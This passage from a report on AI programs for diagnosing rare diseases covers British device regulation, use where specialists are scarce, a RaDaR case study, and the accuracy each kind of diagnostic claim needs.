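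Great Britain regulates diagnostic software, whether it analyses symptoms or variants, as a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older European law. Manufacturers can certify many such programs without an outside assessor, though the government has been working on stricter rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations, so a program that ranks genes using both symptoms and variants would face stricter requirements if sold to the Belfast laboratory than if sold in London. In both places, accredited laboratories are responsible for checking that any software they use works for their patients.

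### Where specialists or sequencing are scarce

In many places, patients would get no diagnosis without a program. China Daily (2026) presents DeepRare partly as a way to confirm cases where genetic testing is hard to get. The Chamber of Commerce argues that generative AI devices could widen access to care in underserved communities, and that badly calibrated rules would delay this. The laboratory association ADLM makes a related argument for laboratory-developed tests, which often serve patients with rare diseases because no commercial test exists.

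The 113 patients in Chen and colleagues' study of repeated visits waited a mean of 46 months from first symptoms until a doctor suspected the right disease, and 40 of those months passed before they reached a specialist centre. Nearly all had already been to other hospitals. A program that prompted earlier referral could help such patients even if its first guess were often wrong.

RaDaR might help doctors choose which test to order. One patient had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and blood tests, including exome sequencing, had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested an overgrowth disorder caused by variants in *PIK3CA*. These variants often exist only in the affected tissue, so a blood test can miss them. Doctors first considered the disease at the fourth visit, and a tissue sample supported the diagnosis several months after RaDaR's suggestion.

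A program that suggests a referral or a test can be held to a lower standard, because if the suggestion is wrong, the patient usually loses some time and money, and the next result may correct the mistake. A doctor with no specialist to call could reasonably use a program that puts the right disease in its top five for half of patients, provided the doctor knows this figure and the program presents the five as possibilities.

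The same reasoning does not extend to telling a family that a variant is the cause. Programs are likely to be least accurate where specialists are scarce, because patient records there are shorter and fewer published cases come from the local population. Wrong answers are also less likely to be noticed there, since there may be no second laboratory or clinic to question them. The prenatal test in the earlier example would mislead parents just as badly in a country with few geneticists as in one with many.

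Local trials are also more important where expert review is scarce. Where there is none, a study could compare the program with what local doctors do now and send samples abroad to confirm the answers. Peking Union's trial includes hospitals in Lhasa, Xining and Guiyang, so it may show how much such a system helps doctors outside the largest centres.

A region that can sequence patients but has no one to interpret the results can send the data to reviewers elsewhere. Austin-Tse and colleagues reported an average of 7.3 hours per case, so 100 patients would take about 730 hours, or four to five months of one analyst's working time. A ranker that safely shortened the candidate list would reduce that time, and its developer would have to prove only the weakest of the three claims.
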